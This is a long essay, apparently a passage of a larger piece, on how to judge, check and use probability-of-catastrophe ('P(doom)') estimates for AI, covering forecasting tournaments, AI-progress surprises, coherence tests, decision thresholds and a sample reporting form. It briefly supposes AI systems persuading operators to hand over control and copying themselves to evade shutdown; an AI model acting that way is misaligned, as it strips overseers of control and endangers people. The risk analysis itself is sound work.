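Some forecasts are bold enough to test sooner. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put "maybe 20%" on AI misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year, either because people are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. wennerberg (2026) quotes the post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* An uneventful year would favour a critic who said 1% by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24. If both repeated their forecasts every year and nothing happened, the ratio would take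 about 14 years to reach 20 to 1. But Shlegeris's outcome includes disasters that people would survive, so people could also be alive to see him proved right.

Some philosophers doubt that humanity's survival is any evidence that the risk was low, because anyone able to check will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record therefore understates the rate of disasters that would have prevented anyone from existing to study them. They called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

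The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas of the University of Oxford has argued more generally that the anthropic shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk. The firing squad seems the closer parallel for P(doom), since the forecaster, like the prisoner, is already alive when the danger begins. The choice makes little difference here, because survival to 2036 favours 1% over Hubinger's 10% by a factor of only 1.1 if it counts as evidence, and not at all if it doesn't.

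### How the tournament's forecasters did

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both events a few years away and catastrophes by 2100, so their accuracy on the near-term questions can be compared with the probabilities they gave for catastrophe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, though that total seems to count each part and each date separately. The organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered AI benchmarks and other signs of progress in AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

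Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet the typical participant failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

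Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

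All four questions depended on how fast language models improved. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent. The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

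The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting one another's answers had given lower probabilities of AI catastrophe. This would support the lower estimates if those participants were also better at predicting events, but on the evidence so far, people who predict events well are no less worried than the rest.

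There could still be a real link that went undetected, though. With at most 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and a score based on 38 overlapping questions is a noisy measure of skill. If skill accounted for a third of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and worry would show up as only 0.14. More of the questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

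### Forecasts of AI progress by late 2026

The surprises continued after 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

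Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he made his early mistakes partly because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

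The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey from 2024. By Todd's account, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

A median date doesn't show how surprised people should have been, because someone whose median is 2054 might still give a good chance to 2030. Short-run probabilities show this better. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. The expert panel's 2025 forecasts for 2040 were also badly split, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more and another quarter giving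 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through X and a newsletter. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The respondents' median forecasts for AI benchmarks were mostly close, but they too underestimated revenue.

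| Who forecast | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified score (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench score (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
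| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Expert panel | Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The last forecast comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so AI had nearly reached the level the experts forecast for December before the survey closed.

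These results are not a strong reason to trust whoever expected the fastest progress, because a person who always expects fast progress will look good in any fast period, whether or not she can forecast. Only a slowdown would distinguish her from a skilled forecaster. The misses also share a cause, as in the tournament, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later.

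### Whether underestimating capability means underestimating danger

Sceptics about AI catastrophe generally underestimated how fast AI would progress. Whether they should now raise their P(doom) depends on why it was low.

Anyone whose estimate for this century was low because they expected powerful AI to arrive late, as many superforecasters in the tournament seem to have done, should raise it if powerful AI arrives decades sooner than they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also linked faster progress to higher risk, giving a median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If a panellist shared those medians and recent events raised her credence in rapid progress from 50% to 90%, she should raise her overall estimate from 6% to 9.2%.

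*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, reports a similar connection. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Anyone who accepts those figures but underestimated how soon AI would gain these abilities has also underestimated the danger.

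Other sceptics have no such reason to update. Those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Raising that to 100%, without changing their view of how dangerous such AI would be, would raise their median P(doom) only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their figure was low because they doubted that very capable AI would soon destroy humanity. Mathematics benchmarks don't test that, since it depends on whether AI systems pursue harmful goals, who deploys them, and how well other people and other AI systems can stop them.

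AI researchers as a group now expect advanced AI sooner, but they haven't become more worried about it. Their pooled forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and it was also 5% in 2023. They may believe the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. Or 5% may be a habitual way of saying "unlikely but not impossible", in which case news about AI wouldn't change it.

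The few settled forecasts that concern danger directly had mixed results. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year, but only about 0.6% did. So even a worried group underestimated how much AI could help people make weapons and overestimated public concern. However, a company's rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how much harm anyone has done with it.

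### Longer horizons, rarer events and other subjects

Forecasting skill on short-run questions about world affairs persists over time. In the contests that gave superforecasters their name, about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. An analyst who uses such a record to judge someone's P(doom) has to assume that the skill carries over to forecasts spanning decades, to events that have never happened, and to a subject where ordinary methods may fail.

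Few studies test forecasting accuracy over decades instead of months, because the results take so long to arrive. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found in a 2019 review that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score or lacked probabilities. One exception is a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, covering up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders. Expertise can therefore remain useful for 25 years, but the study deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

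Short-run scores can reward forecasters for assuming that nothing will change. That rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The same rule gives a probability of zero to every disaster without a precedent. A forecaster who leans towards "no change" will usually have an excellent record, but that record won't show how well she would forecast such a disaster.

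Performance on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters, depends on the kind of question. Some questions come automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the first kind in May 2026. In July a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on the second kind, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with new models.

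The result on market questions may be weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Forecasters see the current market price when they answer, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares their scores with those prices. By 11 August the test had covered 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster can do well on such questions by mostly trusting the price, but there is no meaningful market price for AI catastrophe.

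Rankings also change with the choice of questions. A team of ten professional forecasters still beat the best bots across 99 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

AI progress is the clearest case where forecasting skill fails to transfer from other fields. Alexander calls it an anomaly because people and AI systems that forecast well elsewhere underestimate it every year. Some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a problem. A 5% forecast should come true one time in 20, and a few related surprises are compatible with good judgement. But if skill at forecasting elections and oil prices carried over fully to AI, forecasters should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it, and most of their errors have been underestimates.

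The Forecasting Research Institute offers the ForecastBench result as some reason to trust its automated risk forecasts, which give a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The result supports using AI to forecast next month's conflicts or share prices, but nobody has tested whether the same models can tell a 6% chance of mass death by 2050 from a 0.6% chance.

### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can look for faults in an estimate without waiting for the outcome. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) does this for panels of language models that estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It tests whether the estimates respond sensibly to evidence, whether the models accurately predict verifiable related quantities, and whether the estimates match those of human experts. Agreement with experts is the weakest of these tests for P(doom), because the experts disagree with one another and the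 models were trained on text that includes their opinions.

A person's probabilities should be coherent. For example, extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, and a later deadline can't lower the probability. If forecasts break such rules, we can improve them without knowing what will happen. Someone who gives 3% to extinction from AI and 2% to extinction from any cause can change both to 2.5%. Her total Brier score then improves by 0.00005 if humanity survives or dies out because of AI, and by about 0.01 if it dies out for another reason. De Finetti proved that incoherent forecasts can always be improved in this way.

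More coherent forecasters also seem to be more accurate. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters extra, logically related questions, corrected their inconsistent answers and gave more weight to the most coherent people. On questions with known answers, the weighted average was up to 30% more accurate than a simple average. An interviewer could do the same for P(doom) by asking about several deadlines and causes. But coherent answers can still be badly wrong, so this method can only remove careless ones.

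Forecasts can also be checked for stability. If someone says 5% in March and 20% in April although nothing relevant has happened, neither number means much. Surveys rarely check this because they usually ask new people each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-surveyed researchers who had taken part in 2016, apparently the first to do so for forecasts of AI progress.

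The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its expert panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI will affect society by 2040. The scale runs from 1 to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants changed their rating by no more than one level, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that.

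Most of the news in those months was about faster progress, so many of the large falls were probably noise. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower an answer, about as many of the large rises were noise too, and only the remaining 4% of participants made a large change because of what they had learned. Asking again after a week instead of nine months would measure the noise directly. However, a stable answer may not reflect careful judgment, since someone could answer 5% each time out of habit.

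A forecaster's credence should change by an amount that fits the new evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply brought forward its forecast for AI that can replace a company's best human researchers. Its most bullish member had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will likely happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They attribute the change to an unexpected estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

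Readers can check the size of such an update with Bayes' rule. Moving from 25% to 60%, for example, multiplies the odds by 4.5, so it is justified only if the news was 4.5 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. It helps to ask the forecaster for that ratio before the news arrives, so that she can't adjust it to fit the conclusion she prefers.

A longer history of updates allows a stricter test. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a person updates correctly, the squared changes in her credence p add up, on average, to the fall in her uncertainty, defined as p(1 − p). Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so her squared changes should total no more than 0.25 on average, even if she eventually learns the answer. Christiano said in 2023 that he might answer 50% one day and 66% another. Each swing from 50% to 66% and back adds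 2 × 0.16², or about 0.05, to his total but leaves his uncertainty unchanged. Five such swings would add slightly more than 0.25, the most that correct updating would produce on average over the whole life of the question.

The opposite fault is to revise too slowly. A forecaster who uses all her evidence can't predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she should make it now. Across the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, AI researchers' forecast date for machines that outperform people at everything moved from 2061 to 2059 and then to 2047. Three surveys of different people are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly, but a forecaster who notices such a pattern in her own revisions should revise further than the latest news alone would justify.

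## Reporting a number and deciding with it

A forecaster with an excellent record can give a coherent, stable P(doom) of 10% and still be badly wrong. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such numbers, and others, including some of the people most worried about AI, want researchers to stop exchanging them. But a government that permits or restricts AI development is betting on the size of the risk whether or not anyone states a probability. A very rough estimate is enough for some of its choices, but the estimates people give are too far apart to settle others.

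### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against using these numbers in policy, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can assign probabilities to one-off events. But they argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody can justify any particular P(doom) to a sceptic.

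A forecaster could try to justify a probability of AI catastrophe from past cases. An insurer prices car insurance from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

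That rules out a precise estimate, but people still know something about the risk. Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a reason to start low, but that AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason to start higher than the historical record suggests. Molly Hickman of Metaculus answers Narayanan and Kapoor with a different example in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Her example shows that numbers can be useful without a clear reference class, but those forecasters had much more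 evidence than forecasters of AI catastrophe have, because Russia had already attacked Ukraine once and its troops were visible in satellite images.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is nothing comparable for AI.

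Forecasters are left to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Their written explanations contained plenty of speculation, such as AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, but no quantitative models of how likely a bad outcome was.

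Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record also can't show whose judgement to trust, because consistently exaggerating tiny risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does so too, except that he never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions before the first is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score.

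That number is so large mostly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand would be enough. It is therefore possible in principle to detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but nobody has a thousand settled questions of that kind about AI, and skill at answering them might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

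Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because it penalizes underestimating a rare event so heavily. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.4%, although her middle value is only 0.1%. But the mean is also the right number to act on, because if she faced many unrelated risks like this one, about 3.4% of them would come true.

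### Whether policy needs a justified number

These replies weaken the argument about legitimacy less than the argument about scores. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser separate the probability that a claim is true from the soundness of the basis for it. In 2007 the head of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a Syrian nuclear reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in this because his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme. Bush decided not to strike. In standard decision theory only the probability should have mattered, but many people think a government needs solid evidence before it harms anyone.

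Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI and conclude that those who want to restrict its development carry the burden of proof. But permitting development may also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Whether a government must justify imposing a restriction or imposing a danger is a political question that a better forecast wouldn't answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on unstated probabilities. They say that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" and would help even if the risk were negligible, and she asks which range. They come close to giving a number when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts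 their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

A reader who commented on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, so a policy should look sensible whether the risk is high or negligible.

### Objections to exchanging P(doom)

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using the term P(doom). He thinks the number conceals how a person expects events to unfold. Laura, for example, is certain that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and gives governments a 50% chance of preventing anyone from building it. Martin is certain that somebody will build it and gives it a 50% chance of being safe. Both have a P(doom) of 50%, but Laura should campaign for a ban and Martin should do safety research.

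Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. Laura's and Martin's answers would immediately show how they differ. But this question is harder to answer, and it still requires probabilities, because most policies only lower the risk and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Another complaint, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a high P(doom) signals commitment to the AI safety community. Some people also refuse to listen to anyone whose figure is too far from their own. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, argues that company leaders quote a chance of apocalypse and then present themselves as the only people who can prevent it.

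People who repeat a probability can also lose track of the outcome or deadline it refers to. Wright notes that Hubinger once put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That figure was for a broader outcome than his recent "over 10%", which is for the death of all humans within ten years, so the gap between them need not mean that he changed his mind. Shendruk (2026), who calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the deadline for Hubinger's recent figure as 2030, six years too early.

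In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford observes that people often use forecasts to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation, and that forecasts only sometimes help anyone decide. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that customers might want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know what to guard against.

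A listener can still learn something from P(doom). When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his P(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. That gap explains much of why they wanted different laws, whereas a gap between 30% and 40% would have explained very little.

### Why not use words instead

Gold proposes that researchers explain how AI could go wrong without giving a probability. The explanation is useful either way, but a warning also has to convey how likely the danger is, and words do this badly. In a test that Hickman cites, 23 NATO officers gave widely differing probabilities for phrases such as "probably" and "little chance". In Alexander's example, a team thinks a crewed Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely". That could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

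Stating probabilities as numbers also makes mistakes easier to spot. In one of Hickman's own examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. Those figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000. If the sceptic had said only that a "negligible" risk would become "small", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

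The public may still assume that a number rests on more evidence than the speaker has. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows. A person can give 50% for heads both on a fair coin and on a coin she knows is biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence she has can ask. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, replies that most listeners don't ask. The probabilities they usually hear, for rain or surgery, come from an established procedure, so they assume that an AI researcher's does too. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess. Valentine is right, which is a reason for researchers to say they are guessing whenever they give the number.

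### When precision matters

Suppose an action costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the action saves p·f·L on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C/(f·L).

Valuing lives in dollars is crude but puts costs and benefits in the same unit. At $1 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The table compares two actions, using invented costs and effects.

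| | Safety research programme | Long pause in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $80 trillion |
| Fraction of the risk removed | 1/1,000 | 1/8 |
| Threshold probability | 0.125% | 8% |
| Average saving if p is 2% | $160 billion | $20 trillion |
| Average saving if p is 20% | $1.6 trillion | $200 trillion |

People who say 2% and people who say 20% should both fund the research, so further argument about who is right would be a waste of time for that decision. They should disagree about the pause, because it costs four times what it saves at 2% but saves two and a half times what it costs at 20%. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, whose median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, would agree on both decisions because neither threshold lies between those medians, even though one is about eight times the other.

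Many real choices resemble the research programme. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, and advising takes little enough effort that he didn't need to know. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* defends precautions on similar grounds, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation. This is a persuasive case for investigation, but it doesn't establish which expensive precautions would be justified.

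The decision depends on f and L as much as on p, because f and L help set the threshold. If the pause removed only a sixteenth of the risk, the threshold would be 16%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI, f would be negative, and a higher P(doom) would strengthen the case against the pause. People who argue about a pause by comparing their P(doom)s may therefore be overlooking a disagreement about f or L.

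Counting future generations can make L so large that the probability hardly affects the decision. If L were a million times larger, the threshold for the pause would fall from 8% to less than one in ten million, and almost any P(doom) would justify the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A policy that depends on such a large L needs a defence of that L.

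Gowers shortens this calculation by assuming that mathematicians lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which gives his estimate of over eight million lives. Mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if it is 10%, but all of it if it is 0.1%.

### When the estimate already counts the action

The p in the formula has to be the probability if nobody takes the action, but people usually state a P(doom) that allows for what they expect others to do. Suppose a government is considering mandatory inspections of AI companies. A forecaster thinks the risk is 2% with inspections and 12% without them, and thinks the government has an 80% chance of introducing them. Her P(doom) is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%, or 4%.

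Now suppose inspections are worth doing only if they lower the risk by more than five percentage points. An official who sees her 4% estimate will reject them, since removing the whole risk would lower it by only four points. But her estimate was low because she expected him to approve the inspections. They would lower the risk by ten points, and rejecting them raises it to 12%.

The reader who raised this problem in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids as an example. If astronomers were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened Earth, the risk would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The asteroid risk without human action is easy to estimate, but AI would pose no risk at all without human action, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.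 The reader concluded that the lack of a natural baseline makes probabilities useless here.

That goes too far. The official needs two causal forecasts, one with inspections and one without, that both allow for everything else people will do. He doesn't need an estimate of the risk in a world where nobody does anything about AI. Circularity also matters much less to an individual, whose own choices will hardly change the risk.

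### Own reasoning and deference

An estimate that defers to other informed people is usually better to act on, but an estimate based only on a person's own reasoning is better for combining with other people's estimates.

Three researchers give their estimates in turn. On their own reasoning they would say 2%, 30% and 40%, which average 24%. But the second hears the first and says 16%, halfway between 2% and 30%. The third hears both, averages their answers to get 9%, and says 24.5%, halfway between 9% and 40%. The three stated estimates average 14%. Each concession was reasonable, but the first speaker's opinion now has 63% of the weight in the average because she spoke first.

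Asking for both numbers solves this. If the third researcher says "40% on my own reasoning, 24.5% after listening to the others", a listener can pool the 40% and also see how much she defers.

### A firm 10% and a soft 10%

Two people may both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, but one has studied the risk for years and is unlikely to move by more than a point, while the other expects that an hour's argument could take him to 2% or 18%. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, calls the stability of an estimate its resilience. He recommends giving an exact estimate along with how far more thought would probably move it, for example a 12% chance of famine that another five hours' work might shift by six points.

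If they have to decide about the pause immediately, both should support it, because 10% is above the 8% threshold and the pause would on average save $20 trillion more than it costs. They should act differently if they have an hour to spare. The firm estimate might move to 9% or 11%, which wouldn't change the decision. The soft one is equally likely to become 2% or 18%. At 2%, the pause would lose $60 trillion and he should oppose it, while at 18% it would gain $100 trillion. If he waits for the argument before deciding, he can expect to gain $50 trillion instead of $20 trillion, so the hour is worth $30 trillion, assuming that the argument really would move him that far and for good reasons.

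Resilience is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness to new information. They treat it as one of three parts of confidence, along with the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. In one of their experiments, all three affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, so each is worth reporting to an audience.

Lewis objects to rounding, citing evidence that even mediocre forecasters' probabilities become less accurate when sorted into seven categories. But that evidence comes from questions whose answers are now known. Nobody has shown that rounding a forecaster's 12% for AI catastrophe to 10% loses any information, and to most listeners 12% sounds like the result of a calculation. *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts avoid numbers for fear of implying more precision than they have. Giving a round number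 and saying how resilient it is should reassure them.

### Probability ranges

Someone who can't settle on a best estimate might say "2% to 20%", which philosophers call an imprecise probability. She would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for less than 2 cents and sell one for more than 20 cents, but she isn't committed to doing either at prices in between. This differs from a tentative 10%, which is still a best estimate.

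Public figures who give a range seldom explain what they mean by it. Amodei's 10–25% could be an imprecise probability or a guess at what his estimate would be after more thought. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, gave 5–50%, and according to Wright he meant that his estimate fluctuates between those figures.

A range is enough to make a decision when all of it lies on one side of the threshold. Someone whose range is 2% to 20% should fund the research programme, because its threshold is 0.125%. The threshold for the pause is 8%, which falls inside the range, so the range alone can't settle that decision. They could add a rule, such as preparing for the worst case or keeping to the status quo unless the whole range favours a change. But the first rule means acting on 20% and the second means acting on 2%, so either one relies on a single number that nobody has had to defend.

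A person whose probability is a range may also turn down a sure profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose her range for an ordinary event is 2% to 20%. Someone offers her a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and then a ticket for 85 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. She may refuse both, because 10% falls within her range for the event happening and 85% falls within her range of 80% to 98% for it not happening. Together the tickets would have cost 95 cents and paid exactly $1, for a sure profit of 5 cents.

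A very wide range can also make learning impossible. Someone might think it most modest to say that P(doom) could be anything above 0% and below 100%, but then no ordinary evidence will ever narrow the range. Evidence can move the values in the middle, but there will still be values arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%.

### A form for reporting an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. A short form can collect this explanation and prevent most of the misunderstandings described above. The table shows a completed form for Nadia, an invented researcher at an AI company.

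| Item | Nadia's answer, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5,000 humans are alive on 31 December 2036 because AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them |
| Assumptions | None about regulation or the pace of AI; allows for what governments and companies will probably do |
| Estimate to act on | 6% |
| Estimate from her own reasoning | 12%, lowered because forecasters she respects say much less |
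| Resilience | After a day with a well-informed sceptic, she would probably be between 3% and 10% |
| Basis | Judgement from published arguments and tests of present models; no accepted theory or data on past cases |
| Main crux | Evaluators find by the end of 2028 that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown: 25% likely; 12% if they do, 4% if they don't |
| Effect of a policy | 4% if governments require independent testing before release, 8% if they don't; she gives the requirement a 50% chance |
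| Interests | Salary and shares from an AI company |

Averaging Nadia's estimates over the crux gives 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%, which matches her overall estimate. Averaging over the policy also gives 6% (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 8%), provided that governments are no more likely to require testing if AI is dangerous. An official deciding on the testing requirement should use the policy estimates of 8% and 4%, while an analyst pooling several researchers' views should use the 12%. Nadia's overall estimate easily justifies the research programme in the earlier example. It doesn't settle whether to pause, because it is below the 8% threshold but a day's discussion could raise it above that.

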